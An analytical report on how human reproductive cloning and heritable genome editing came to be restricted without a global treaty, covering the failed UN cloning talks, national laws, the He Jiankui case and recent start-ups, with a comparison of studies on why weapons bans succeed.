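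Not every threatened country left the Mine Ban Treaty. Norway borders Russia and supports Ukraine, but its government stayed, arguing that withdrawals would weaken the stigma everywhere. Ivanova (2026) notes in *Eastern Europe, Divided by a Mine Wall* that Belarus, Russia's ally, has also stayed. Norway had hosted the final negotiations and had staked more of its reputation on the treaty than Finland or Poland, which did not become parties until 2012. It also has a much shorter border with Russia than Finland does. Geography and reputation both gave Norway reasons to stay, so we cannot tell from its decision how much stigma contributed.

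## Bundled aims: why human cloning is widely banned without a global treaty

Almost no government opposed a ban on cloning people, yet no global treaty bans it, whereas landmines were banned by treaty even though the largest military powers refused to join. Talks on cloning at the United Nations ran from 2001 to 2005 and failed because some governments insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for research, an issue that deeply divided states.

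### Cloning for birth and cloning for research

To clone a mammal, scientists remove the nucleus from an egg and replace it with the nucleus of a body cell, which carries nearly all of the donor's genes. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would then place the resulting embryo in a woman's womb so that she could give birth to a child with the donor's genes. In research cloning, often called therapeutic cloning, scientists grow the embryo for a few days and take stem cells from it, which destroys it. They hope to use the cells to grow tissue that a patient's body would not reject.

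Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, and at the UN the most common objection was that it would violate human dignity. Cloning was also dangerous. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals die early or have serious defects. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes an ethical debate in which some people defended cloning as a matter of reproductive freedom or a treatment for infertility, while others feared that parents would expect a clone to live like the person it was copied from. Both sides mostly agreed that trying it on people would be wrong while the risks to mother and child were so high.

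Research cloning divided governments because its acceptability depends on the moral status of an embryo. People who believe that human life begins at fertilisation, or at the equivalent point in cloning, think a scientist who clones an embryo has already made a human being. Research and reproductive cloning also share every step up to the transfer into the womb, so a government that allows cloned embryos in laboratories has only that step left to police.

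### The Franco-German proposal

On 7 August 2001 several researchers told the US National Academy of Sciences that they planned to clone people. Within days, France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to start work on a treaty against reproductive cloning, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. In November the Assembly's legal committee, which includes every member state, approved the first step without a vote.

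France and Germany had banned research cloning at home but deliberately left it out of their proposed treaty. According to the United Nations summary of the November meeting, the German delegate, Christian Much, argued that only a narrow treaty could be ready in time to "win the race against some irresponsible researchers", and that only a binding rule could prevent "dishonest competition" between research institutions. *UN Begins Considering “Clone and Kill” Convention*, by C-Fam, a Catholic campaign group that wanted a total ban, quotes him as calling the narrow scope a "tactical consideration". The Vatican's observer told the same meeting that the treaty should also cover research cloning.

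### The rival proposal and the one-vote postponement

By early 2002 the United States was lobbying against the Franco-German plan for a treaty on reproductive cloning alone. Langlois explains that some states feared such a treaty would implicitly endorse research cloning. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, an account by an American campaign group, reports that about 40 countries wanted a ban on both kinds of cloning by that autumn. In early 2003 the German parliament told its government to stop advocating a treaty that appeared to tolerate research cloning.

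Some countries had reasons besides moral objections for wanting the wider ban. Nigeria's delegate warned that developing countries would have to supply the millions of embryos that research needed. *Consideration at the United Nations of an International Prohibition on the Cloning* (2007) adds that countries without the technology saw a chance to limit what countries with it could do.

In the autumn of 2003, the committee had two drafts before it. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other states proposed negotiating a ban on all human cloning. Belgium, Britain, China and 11 others proposed a treaty that would ban reproductive cloning and let each state decide whether to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning. Ten countries that had sponsored the narrower proposal in 2001, including Costa Rica, Italy and Spain, now supported the total ban. Lorenzi reported in *Ban reproductive cloning,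 scientists urge UN* that 63 science academies wanted a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning but not on research cloning, which they wanted to stay legal.

On 6 November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, asked the committee to put off the question for two years. Iran's delegate said that the Islamic states were not taking sides and that more time might produce a consensus. Belgium and India spoke for the motion. Spain and Uganda opposed it, although Uganda was a member of the organisation. Nigeria also voted no. Its delegate pointed out that the committee had already deferred the question for a year in 2002 and asked whether the next delay would be four years.

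The motion to postpone passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the roll call in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. Britain, China and other supporters of research cloning voted for it, as did nearly all the Islamic countries. So did France and Germany, which opposed research cloning but, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, expected negotiations on those terms to achieve little. The United States, most of Latin America and many small island states voted against it.

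The General Assembly, unlike the weapons talks in Geneva, can decide by majority, so one more vote on the other side might have allowed negotiations on a total ban. The resulting treaty would probably have lacked depth. When supporters of the total ban tried to reverse the postponement in December, Britain's delegate said his country would never join a convention that banned research cloning worldwide (United Nations' *General Assembly Decides to Include Item on Reproductive Cloning in Its Agenda*). The Assembly then shortened the delay to one year, but the two groups were no closer to agreement in 2004. That November they gave up on a treaty and agreed to work on a non-binding declaration that Italy had proposed.

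### The 2005 declaration

The General Assembly adopted the United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The Assembly asked states to ban all human cloning, but only so far as it is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Governments can therefore read the declaration as a total ban or as a ban on reproductive cloning only, depending on whether they think research cloning violates human dignity.

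| Country | Postpone the talks? (2003) | Adopt the declaration? (2005) | Position on research cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes | Opposed it, but had no federal ban |
| Costa Rica | No | Yes | Opposed |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Banned at home |
| France | Yes | No | Banned at home, but against a worldwide ban |
| Norway | No | No | Banned at home |
| Spain | No | No | Opposed in 2003, in favour by 2005 |
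| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Allowed under licence |
| China | Yes | No | Allowed under strict controls |

All eight opposed reproductive cloning. In the explanations published with the roll call (United Nations, 2005), several states that voted no objected to the words "human life", which they thought could be read as calling for a total ban. Britain's delegate blamed the "intransigence" of states that would not accept other countries' decisions to allow research. Singapore's delegate said that states still agreed unanimously on banning reproductive cloning and that others had "hijacked" the original initiative. Costa Rica's delegate blamed a small group of states that had rejected any reference to human life.

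Norway voted no even though its law already banned both reproductive and research cloning. Its delegate objected that the declaration did not reflect the views of all states. The no votes therefore can't all be counted as support for cloning, or even for research cloning alone.

Russia's delegate told the Assembly that his country had voted in favour, but the roll call lists it as absent. Russia was one of seven states that later told the UN they had meant to vote yes. This probably explains why the Center for Genetics and Society counts 87 votes in favour instead of 84.

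### The bans that spread without a treaty

National bans had been spreading since the announcement of Dolly's birth in 1997. Israel prohibited human cloning in 1998, at first for five years, and Japan passed a law in 2000. In Britain a judge ruled in November 2001 that the existing law on embryos did not cover cloned ones, and Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks.

International bodies also acted quickly. In November 1997, UNESCO adopted a declaration on the human genome which says that states should not permit reproductive cloning. The UN General Assembly endorsed it unanimously the following year. The Council of Europe opened a protocol against human cloning for signature in January 1998. The protocol is binding, but only 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified it by 2016. It supplements the Oviedo Convention, which also forbids altering inherited genes, and a state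 must join the convention to join the protocol. Britain found the convention too strict and Germany found it too weak, so both stayed out of the protocol even though they ban reproductive cloning.

An early, undated count in the Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* found that fewer than 30 of 191 states had outlawed reproductive cloning. *Is Human Reproductive Cloning Inevitable* (Tobin, Kuppuswamy and colleagues, 2007) reported that more than 50 had done so by 2007 and that no country had passed a law to allow it. The latest figures come from a survey of 50 countries cited in *Stem Cell Statute in Jordan* (2020). All 50 banned reproductive cloning, 45 by law and five through guidelines, and 37 also banned research cloning. The survey does not cover the other 140 or so countries, and many poorer countries probably have no rule.

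Tobin and colleagues concluded that these laws were strong evidence of a customary rule against reproductive cloning, which could bind states without a treaty. But in Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*, Tobin also warned that without an international ban, the International Court of Justice might find cloning legal in some countries.

### UNESCO's attempts to reopen the question

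Tobin and his colleagues at the United Nations University, a UN research body, thought that a binding ban on reproductive cloning, with research left to each state, had the best political chance, according to the university's *Expect birth of first human clone soon, says UNU report* (2007). Belgium had proposed something close to this in 2003. UNESCO took up the idea in 2008, and Langlois, who attended several of the meetings, describes what happened.

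UNESCO has a committee of independent bioethics experts and another of government representatives. A working group of the experts recommended a treaty on human cloning in 2008, withdrew the recommendation in 2009 because governments seemed no closer to agreement, and revived it in 2010. The American delegation was puzzled that the idea had returned. Germany and Brazil also preferred to leave things as they were, and one expert asked why the two countries considered a treaty premature in 2010 when they had thought it timely in 2001.

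In 2011 the working group proposed banning reproductive cloning, by treaty or moratorium, and leaving research cloning to national law. The experts did not adopt the text because some now doubted the ethical case against reproductive cloning and others saw no point in continuing while governments disagreed. The chair refused to hold a vote because the committee had always worked by consensus, which in effect gave each member a veto. UNESCO's experts recommended a treaty again in 2015, and this time the government representatives called their work "pertinent and timely". UNESCO did not start drafting a treaty, and the experts' next programme did not include cloning.

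Langlois thinks short meetings and bargaining between states were partly to blame for the lack of a global treaty, and suggests workshops where governments could compare their laws. But the chair believed agreement would always be impossible, because the dispute was about the status of the early embryo, which more time would not settle.

### How a disputed aim can sink an agreed one

Britain, China and Belgium seem to have preferred a ban on reproductive cloning alone to no treaty, and no treaty to a ban that also covered research cloning. The United States, Costa Rica and their allies wanted to ban both, but many of them seem to have preferred no treaty to one that appeared to tolerate research cloning. Each draft therefore faced a large group of states that preferred no treaty, although almost all of them wanted to ban reproductive cloning.

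Some supporters of a total ban may have held out because they expected to win, not because they ranked the outcomes this way. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that they believed more countries would come to support the ban once negotiations had begun, and they were close to a majority in the 80–79 vote. If so, they miscalculated, because a majority could start negotiations but could not make Britain or China ratify the result.

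A similar dispute blocked legislation in the United States. The House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate could not agree on whether to include research. The American journal The New Atlantis noted the similarity between the two deadlocks. The Washington Times (2003) pointed out that the worldwide ban the United States was sponsoring at the UN went further than its own law.

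Negotiators can avoid this by leaving out the disputed part. The 1995 laser protocol passed after the states that wanted it to ban production gave way. The parties to the Montreal Protocol began with a few chemicals and added others as agreement grew. France and Germany had planned to do the same with cloning, but their opponents had a reason to reject a partial ban. It would have prohibited the most widely feared use of cloning and so removed much of the public pressure for a wider ban.

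The UNESCO talks suggest that once states have disagreed over reproductive and research cloning together, separating the two does not bring agreement. The 2011 text left research cloning to each state and still failed, partly because delegates expected the earlier quarrel to return. It may also have failed because reproductive cloning no longer seemed urgent.

### Whether a treaty was needed

Nobody is known to have cloned a baby. A company linked to the Raëlian sect announced a birth in December 2002 but never produced evidence. In 2013 scientists in Oregon derived stem cells from cloned human embryos, which showed that the early steps are possible. Yet Greely (2020) points out in *‘A real mystery’* that nobody has since announced an attempt to make a cloned child, even though many countries have never banned it. On this evidence, the world did not need a treaty to prevent human cloning.

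One reason is that few people have much to gain from human cloning. Most infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, and neither armies nor large industries have any use for cloned people. The technique also remains unsafe. In 2018, Chinese scientists cloning macaque monkeys from foetal cells transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogates to get two live births. *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* reports that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine considers cloning unethical as a fertility treatment because of the abnormalities seen in cloned animals. In many places where human cloning is legal, a doctor who tried it would still risk a lawsuit and a ruined career.

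Greely's observation is weaker evidence about countries without any rule than it appears. The United States has no federal ban, but its Food and Drug Administration has claimed since 1998 that nobody may attempt reproductive cloning without its permission. Many of the countries with the best fertility clinics have bans, and these may have deterred the people most able to try. A failed attempt would also be easy to hide. Still, the restraint has lasted more than two decades without a binding global rule, so the German delegate's fear of a race between laboratories proved exaggerated.

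Low demand may also help to explain why the talks failed. Canada and Norway moved talks on banning mines and cluster munitions out of a deadlocked forum because the weapons were killing civilians. Belgium and its allies could have negotiated a reproductive cloning treaty among willing states in the same way, but no government organised one. Bundling kept the treaty from passing at the UN, and governments had little reason to negotiate it elsewhere.

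If cloning became safe, demand might grow, and clinics in countries without a ban could sell it to foreigners, as they already do with three-person IVF. Langlois notes that most national laws on cloning mention only the transfer of a nucleus into an egg, so they do not cover newer methods. One possible method would start from adult cells reprogrammed to behave like embryonic cells.

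## Restraint by scientists and national laws: heritable genome editing

At least three children carry heritable changes that a scientist made to their genes when they were embryos. Nobody is known to have cloned a baby, but the legal position of the two technologies is much the same. Heritable genome editing is covered by national laws and guidelines, one European convention and a series of statements by scientists, but no global treaty.

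### Treating a patient and changing an embryo

CRISPR, a gene-editing method developed in 2012 and 2013, uses a guide molecule to direct a cutting protein to a chosen point in the DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it may disable the gene or take up a correction. In December 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). Doctors remove blood-forming cells from the patient, edit them in a laboratory and put them back. The patient's children do not inherit the edit, and the patient can weigh the risks before agreeing.

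In heritable editing, a doctor starts a pregnancy with an altered embryo, egg or sperm, and the child can pass the change on. *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), a report by American and British science academies, warns that some effects may not appear until later generations. Several countries allow scientists to edit embryos in laboratory research, where the embryos are never transferred to a womb and nobody inherits the changes.

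Heritable genome editing is not yet reliable enough for a clinic. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) explains that an edit can disturb other genes or miss some of the embryo's cells. If the missed cells grow into the liver, an edit meant to prevent liver disease may not work. Laboratory staff can test a few cells before the embryo transfer, but testing all of them would destroy the embryo.

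Few couples would need heritable genome editing even if it worked. Fertility clinics can already test embryos and transfer only healthy ones. When both parents carry one faulty copy of the gene behind cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a 75 per cent chance of not having the disease. With five embryos, the chance that all have it is 0.25⁵, about one in a thousand. Testing cannot help couples whose embryos will all inherit a disorder, for example when both parents have cystic fibrosis. Such couples may become more common as treatment improves and more people with inherited diseases have children. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* notes that patients who receive gene-editing treatments can still pass on their mutations.

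### What the 2020 survey counted

Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries, collecting laws, regulations, guidelines, codes and treaties, and classified each country according to the wording. They found relevant documents in 96 countries. Seventy-five of these prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions. The other 21 had unclear policies or none on this point, and no country expressly permitted it. Countries agreed much less on laboratory research. Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* reports that 11 countries explicitly allowed it, 23 prohibited it, six had unclear policies and 56 had none.

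Levrier disputed how the survey had classified France, Mexico and Japan. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021), in *Response to Levrier re*, replied that he had cited a report, parliamentary debates and social media comments instead of policy documents. They added that they had not tried to predict how courts or parliaments might change the rules.

Even reading only the wording of these laws requires judgement, as the excerpts in Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6*, show. Canada's 2004 law plainly forbids any change to an embryo's genome that descendants could inherit. Burundi's law forbids genetic manipulation that would "denature the human species", which the survey counts as a prohibition on use in pregnancy. Mexico's entry relies on a regulatory passage that does not mention genes and allows research on assisted fertilisation only to solve infertility.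 Panama, one of the countries with exceptions, punishes altering human genes unless the purpose is to remove or reduce a genetic defect or serious illness, an exception that could cover the use that supporters of heritable editing propose.

The survey also gives a guideline with no penalty the same weight as a criminal law. Its count is therefore a good measure of how many governments disapprove, but it doesn't reliably show how many would punish anyone. Some of its authors work for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns on the issue, though they published the documents so that others could check them.

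No later survey has replaced this one, and Zou and colleagues still used its figures in 2025. The Center for Genetics and Society argues that a global treaty could be within reach because so many countries agree. The cloning talks are a reason to doubt this, since they failed even though almost every government opposed cloning a baby.

### Laws older than the technique

Most of these rules were not a response to CRISPR. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* (2014) found that 13 of 14 countries that allowed research on human embryonic stem cells already prohibited changing inherited genes. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* (Liu, 2020) reproduces a wider count of 39 countries, in which 25 had a ban in law, four had a ban in guidelines, nine were ambiguous, and one was "restrictive".

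Lawmakers could act so early because they banned the result, whatever the method. Costa Rica's 1995 decree, for example, forbids manipulating an embryo's genetic code by any means, whereas many cloning laws name a particular technique. Scientists had been adding genes to mouse embryos since the early 1980s, and many people feared a return to eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children.

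Article 13 of the Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention allows doctors to alter the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. About thirty states have ratified the convention. The Council's bioethics committee reviewed the article in 2021 and concluded that the conditions for changing it had not been met.

The United States has no law that specifically bans heritable editing, but since 2015 Congress has attached a condition, known as a rider, to the FDA's annual funding. Anyone who wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the FDA, and the trial can normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it objects. The rider forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification, and the application is legally treated as never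 received. The 30 days therefore never start, so the trial cannot lawfully begin.

Congress has to renew the rider every year. If the rider lapsed, the FDA would still have to clear each trial of heritable editing. A separate budget rule bars federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos, but in most states scientists can use private money to edit embryos in the laboratory.

### He Jiankui and the first edited children

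On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. In a recording that Stein (2025) quotes, he called them "as healthy as any other babies". The father had HIV and the mother did not. He Jiankui had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Doctors already had safe ways to keep a father's HIV from reaching his children, and nobody has shown that the edit protects the girls. A third edited child was born to another couple in 2019.

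More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement denouncing He Jiankui's experiment within about a day. The organising committee of the Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing, which was about to open in Hong Kong, also condemned the work. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. One colleague received two years in prison and another a suspended sentence of 18 months.

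Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited what He Jiankui did, but they carried no penalties, so prosecutors charged him and two colleagues with practising medicine without a licence. The rules relied on ethics committees at hospitals and universities to stop such work in advance, but the committees did not stop it. Several American scientists had heard about his plans and did not alert the authorities. The public learned of the births only because a reporter found the trial in a registry and He Jiankui then announced them himself. Violations of this ban are harder to detect than illegal emissions of a gas, which can be measured in the air, because an edited child looks like any other.

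China then strengthened its laws. A new article of its Civil Code covers research on human genes and embryos. In December 2020 the legislature amended the Criminal Law to add an offence that includes implanting "genetically edited or cloned human embryos" into people or animals, as quoted in BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. The maximum sentence is seven years. Liu gives maximums of 10 years in Britain and 20 in France.

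China's ethics guidelines of July 2024 call any clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible and forbid it for now. They also set out the conditions under which it could begin, including proven safety and broad public agreement. Zou and colleagues consider this friendlier in tone than earlier rules.

### Three calls for a moratorium

Scientists began trying to restrain one another in 2015, before anyone had used an edited embryo in a pregnancy. Three groups asked for a moratorium.

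| Year | Who asked | What they asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Edward Lanphier, head of the gene-therapy company Sangamo BioSciences, and four co-authors, in the journal *Nature* | A voluntary halt to editing human embryos, eggs and sperm, including in the laboratory | A Chinese team published the first edits to human embryos a month later, and laboratory research continued |
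| 2019 | Eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, among them Emmanuelle Charpentier, Feng Zhang and Eric Lander, in *Nature* | No clinical use anywhere for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Afterwards a country could go ahead only after public notice, international discussion and broad agreement at home | No government formally adopted it. An international commission wrote technical standards instead |
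| 2025 | Two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy and a trade group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine | A ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing | Two American start-ups announced plans to work on it within six months |

The 2015 appeal was the broadest and won the least support. The Chinese team, led by Huang Junjiu, had used embryos that could not develop into babies, and many scientists thought such experiments were the only way to learn whether editing was safe. In December 2015, the organisers of the First International Summit on Human Genome Editing backed laboratory research but said clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it.

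The 2019 group accepted laboratory research and asked for a halt only to pregnancies with edited embryos. It wanted governments to commit to this because He Jiankui had ignored the voluntary norm. Baylis, who led the 2020 survey, signed the call, but Jennifer Doudna, who had helped to invent CRISPR gene editing, did not. The leading science academies preferred to define what a responsible first use would require.

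The 2015 and 2025 appeals both came largely from people who treat patients' own cells. Lanphier, who chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine in 2015, warned in his article that a public outcry over embryos could hold back ordinary gene therapy. The industry had no product to give up and wanted to protect its reputation. This does not make the warning wrong, but it helps to explain why an industry would campaign for a ban on part of its own technology.

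Many scientific bodies avoided the word "moratorium". *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a 2018 review of statements by organisations around the world, found that most opposed heritable editing at the time but only some wanted a moratorium. In 2017 the US National Academies suggested that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for certain serious diseases. In Hong Kong, three days after He Jiankui announced the twins' births, the summit's organisers judged the risks too great but added that it was time to define a "pathway" towards clinical trials. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

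The World Health Organization set up an advisory committee after the births, and in 2021 it published a framework for governing all human genome editing. According to *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*, the topics of the committee's recommendations included medical travel and illegal or unsafe research. The committee also proposed a registry of trials and a way to report malpractice in confidence, which might have exposed He's work earlier. The framework binds no government. The committee wanted a review after three years, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* reports that none had appeared by the end of 2025.

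The third summit, in London in March 2023, took a firmer line than the second. Its organisers dropped the language about a pathway to trials and called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" because it did not meet safety standards and countries had no system to govern it. Even this objection depends partly on safety, so better methods will weaken it.

### Start-ups and the zygote experiment of 2026

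In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company called Manhattan Project, which NPR (2025) described as the first to say publicly that it planned to create gene-edited babies. Tie promised to work "in the light, with transparency". By October the company was called Manhattan Genomics (Mullin, 2025). Undark (2026) reports that it closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and that Tie then started another company, Origin Genomics.

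Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reported in September that Origin Genomics wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. The New York company is testing its technology on cells. Another start-up, Preventive, says it is still doing preclinical research, the work that comes before any trial in people. *Build-A-Baby*, an article from the University of Southern California, reports that Preventive is looking for places to work abroad, including the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be looser.

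The method is also improving. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported editing two places in the DNA of human zygotes, which are single-cell embryos. The team used base editing, which changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Egli's group had found in 2020 that the usual CRISPR cut could make an embryo lose a whole chromosome, so avoiding the cut removes a serious danger. Editing at the single-cell stage should also make it less likely that some cells are left unedited, though this could still happen. The team did not transfer the embryos to a womb.

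*Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a divided reaction to the study. Alexis Komor, who helped develop base editing, thought the team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" and called the work a gateway to enhancement, or editing healthy embryos to give children desirable traits. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for fertility patients, supported the study. No American law forbade the study, so Komor was objecting to the loss of an informal restraint among scientists.

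Genetic enhancement is much further away than correcting single genes. Traits such as intelligence depend on a great many genetic variants and on upbringing, and researchers do not know which combination of variants to change. Fear of enhancement still affects policy, and Japanese officials and journalists routinely describe the country's new law as a measure against "designer babies".

### South Africa and Japan move in opposite directions

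South Africa came closest to permitting heritable genome editing. Its health department published research ethics guidelines in May 2024, and Zou and colleagues considered the section on heritable editing more encouraging than other countries' rules. Scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient groups objected, and the national research ethics council withdrew the section in 2025. A national meeting discussed the question in October 2026 but did not reach a decision.

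South African lawyers also disagree about what the law already forbids. The National Health Act prohibits reproductive cloning, which it defines as manipulating genetic material "in order to achieve the reproduction of a human being", and that definition might cover editing too. The ethics council holds that the Act does not authorise heritable editing. Donrich Thaldar, a law professor at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, argues that heritable editing should come under the constitutional right to make decisions about reproduction, so the state would have to justify any restriction.

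Japan moved from guidelines to a criminal ban. Its guidelines already forbade placing an edited embryo in a womb but set no penalties. In 2019 a government panel called for discussion of a law, and in December 2025 another broadly approved a ban, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies*. Parliament passed the ban on 17 July 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* reports that offenders face up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. The law also covers embryos made from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. Basic research stays legal, but researchers must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days.

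JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reported that many European countries already had enforceable rules. Japanese officials may have learned from those rules, but the reason they gave was that a guideline without penalties might not work.

The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that scientists may soon be able to reverse heritable edits, which would undermine a long-standing objection to them, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). But reversing an edit would presumably mean treating each descendant who had inherited it, and those people would already have lived with its effects. Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want standards with credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

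### Strong ban or unready method?

Nobody has publicly reported another edited baby since the He case, and the law is probably part of the reason. The Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he did not obtain official approval and has not gone ahead. Preventive's search for a foreign site suggests that the American rider is an obstacle, at least to a company that wants to act openly. Other scientists also saw from He's punishment what they could lose, including their careers.

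Three-person IVF suggests that the law alone would not have been enough to restrain heritable editing. The same budget rider blocks three-person IVF in the United States, but the procedure was ready to sell, and the ban only moved it abroad. In 2016 a New York doctor announced the first birth from one version of the technique, after transferring the embryo in Mexico, and clinics in countries without rules now offer it routinely. Heritable editing has not moved abroad in the same way, though many countries have no rule against it. In 2020, 75 countries prohibited it, and more than 100 others either had no clear prohibition or were not in the survey.

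Three-person IVF is an inexact comparison because Britain made it more respectable by licensing it, while no country has licensed heritable editing. Scientists also condemned He far more severely than they did the doctor who went to Mexico. Even so, a clinic that offered editing today could not check that it had worked, and most of its customers would do better with embryo testing. Those two facts explain the lack of a market more simply than fear of prosecution does, particularly in countries with no law against editing.

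Base editing may remove the first of these obstacles within a few years. A company could then make and transfer an edited embryo entirely within a country that has no rule against it. Neither the American rider nor the new Japanese law would prevent this, and the family could take the child home.

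## Which factors predicted the spread of bans

Crootof (2015), Watts, and Scharre and Lamberth all looked for traits that successful weapons bans share, with Scharre and Lamberth using the longest historical record. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof concedes that treating each successful ban as unique is tempting and not inaccurate. The CFC ban came about partly because a chemical company expected to profit from substitutes, and the laser ban partly because of a leaflet at an arms fair.

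### Forty-four attempts to limit weapons

Scharre and Lamberth end their study with a 44-row table of attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Their verdicts on the outcomes add up as follows.

| Outcome | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, fully or for the most part | 24 | Weapons in Antarctica, biological weapons, blinding lasers |
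| Mixed or partial | 5 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| Worked for a time, then collapsed | 3 | Missile defences, medium-range missiles |
| Short-lived | 3 | Bombs dropped from balloons, the size of navies |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, submarines, bombing of undefended cities |
| Unknown | 3 | Ancient rules on poisoned, fire-tipped and concealed weapons |

Excluding attempts with unknown outcomes, 59 per cent succeeded. This rate is surprisingly high, since Scharre and Lamberth also call arms control the exception among states. Some of their verdicts are generous. They list the ban on cluster munitions as generally successful, but they also call its results mixed and note continued use by Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia. Many rows in their table also concern caps on numbers or export controls, and gas and submarines each appear more than once.

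In Scharre and Lamberth's data, attempts to prevent unnecessary suffering succeeded more often than attempts to protect civilians, a pattern they do not discuss. Of the ten attempts with a known outcome that aimed only to spare people unnecessary suffering, mostly soldiers, seven succeeded. Of the eight that aimed only to reduce civilian casualties, two succeeded, the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Rules about wounds usually require militaries to choose a different weapon. Rules that protect civilians have often let militaries keep the weapon but restricted its targets, as with submarines and bombers, and militaries abandoned those restrictions under the pressure of war.

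Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. States broke binding rules when they used gas in the First World War and bombed cities in the Second. But the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that restricts exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons, has mostly held. The superpowers had no written agreement on neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation, but refrained from deploying them.

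Among attempts with a known outcome, 20 of 34 binding rules succeeded, as did four of six informal or unwritten ones. But unwritten understandings are recorded only if they work, because a failed one looks the same as no understanding. The comparison shows that restraint is possible without a treaty, though it is much weaker evidence that treaties add nothing. Scharre and Lamberth think a formal text helps states agree on what they have promised.

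### Whether states want a limit, and whether it can last

Scharre and Lamberth's explanation has two parts, desirability (whether states want a limit) and feasibility (whether it can last). To judge desirability, states weigh a weapon's military value against the cruelty of its wounds, its harm to civilians, and the danger that it will start an arms race or upset the political order. Military value usually counts for more. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, yet the nuclear powers have kept them because no other weapon gives such a decisive advantage.

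The historical record illustrates the four conditions of feasibility:

- **Clarity.** Armies find "no gas" easier to follow than a rule that allows a weapon against some targets and forbids it against others.
- **Ability to comply.** Governments sincerely accepted limits on submarines and bombers, then found that they could not fight effectively within them.
- **Verification.** States must be able to see breaches, but not necessarily through inspectors. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets had none and has largely held in battle.
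- **The number of states that must agree.** The American and Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules, but only two governments had to keep them, and in peacetime.

Many of these agreements depend on fear of reprisal, and the 1925 ban on using gas left many parties free to retaliate. Scharre and Lamberth add that early bans are risky to draft because conditions change. They think such bans work better when they are based on a weapon's purpose, such as blinding people, than on technical details that engineers may soon make obsolete.

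### Three lists compared

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, focuses on the properties of the weapon itself. A weapon is harder to regulate if it reaches enemies that others cannot, as flamethrowers reach soldiers in bunkers, or if it can win a war outright. Weapons that armies have already fielded are also harder to ban, though not impossible. Bullets and shell fragments, which cause wounds that field hospitals know how to treat, have mostly escaped regulation, whereas governments readily banned fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Public notoriety makes a ban easier, while novelty has sometimes made one easier and sometimes harder.

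Crootof counts a ban as successful only if states enact it and it limits use. Her eight traits are:

- the weapon causes unnecessary suffering
- it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians
- it is ineffective
- other means can do the same job
- the prohibition is clear and narrow
- an earlier rule covers the same or a similar weapon
- the public is concerned and campaigners are active
- enough states, including the relevant ones, are committed

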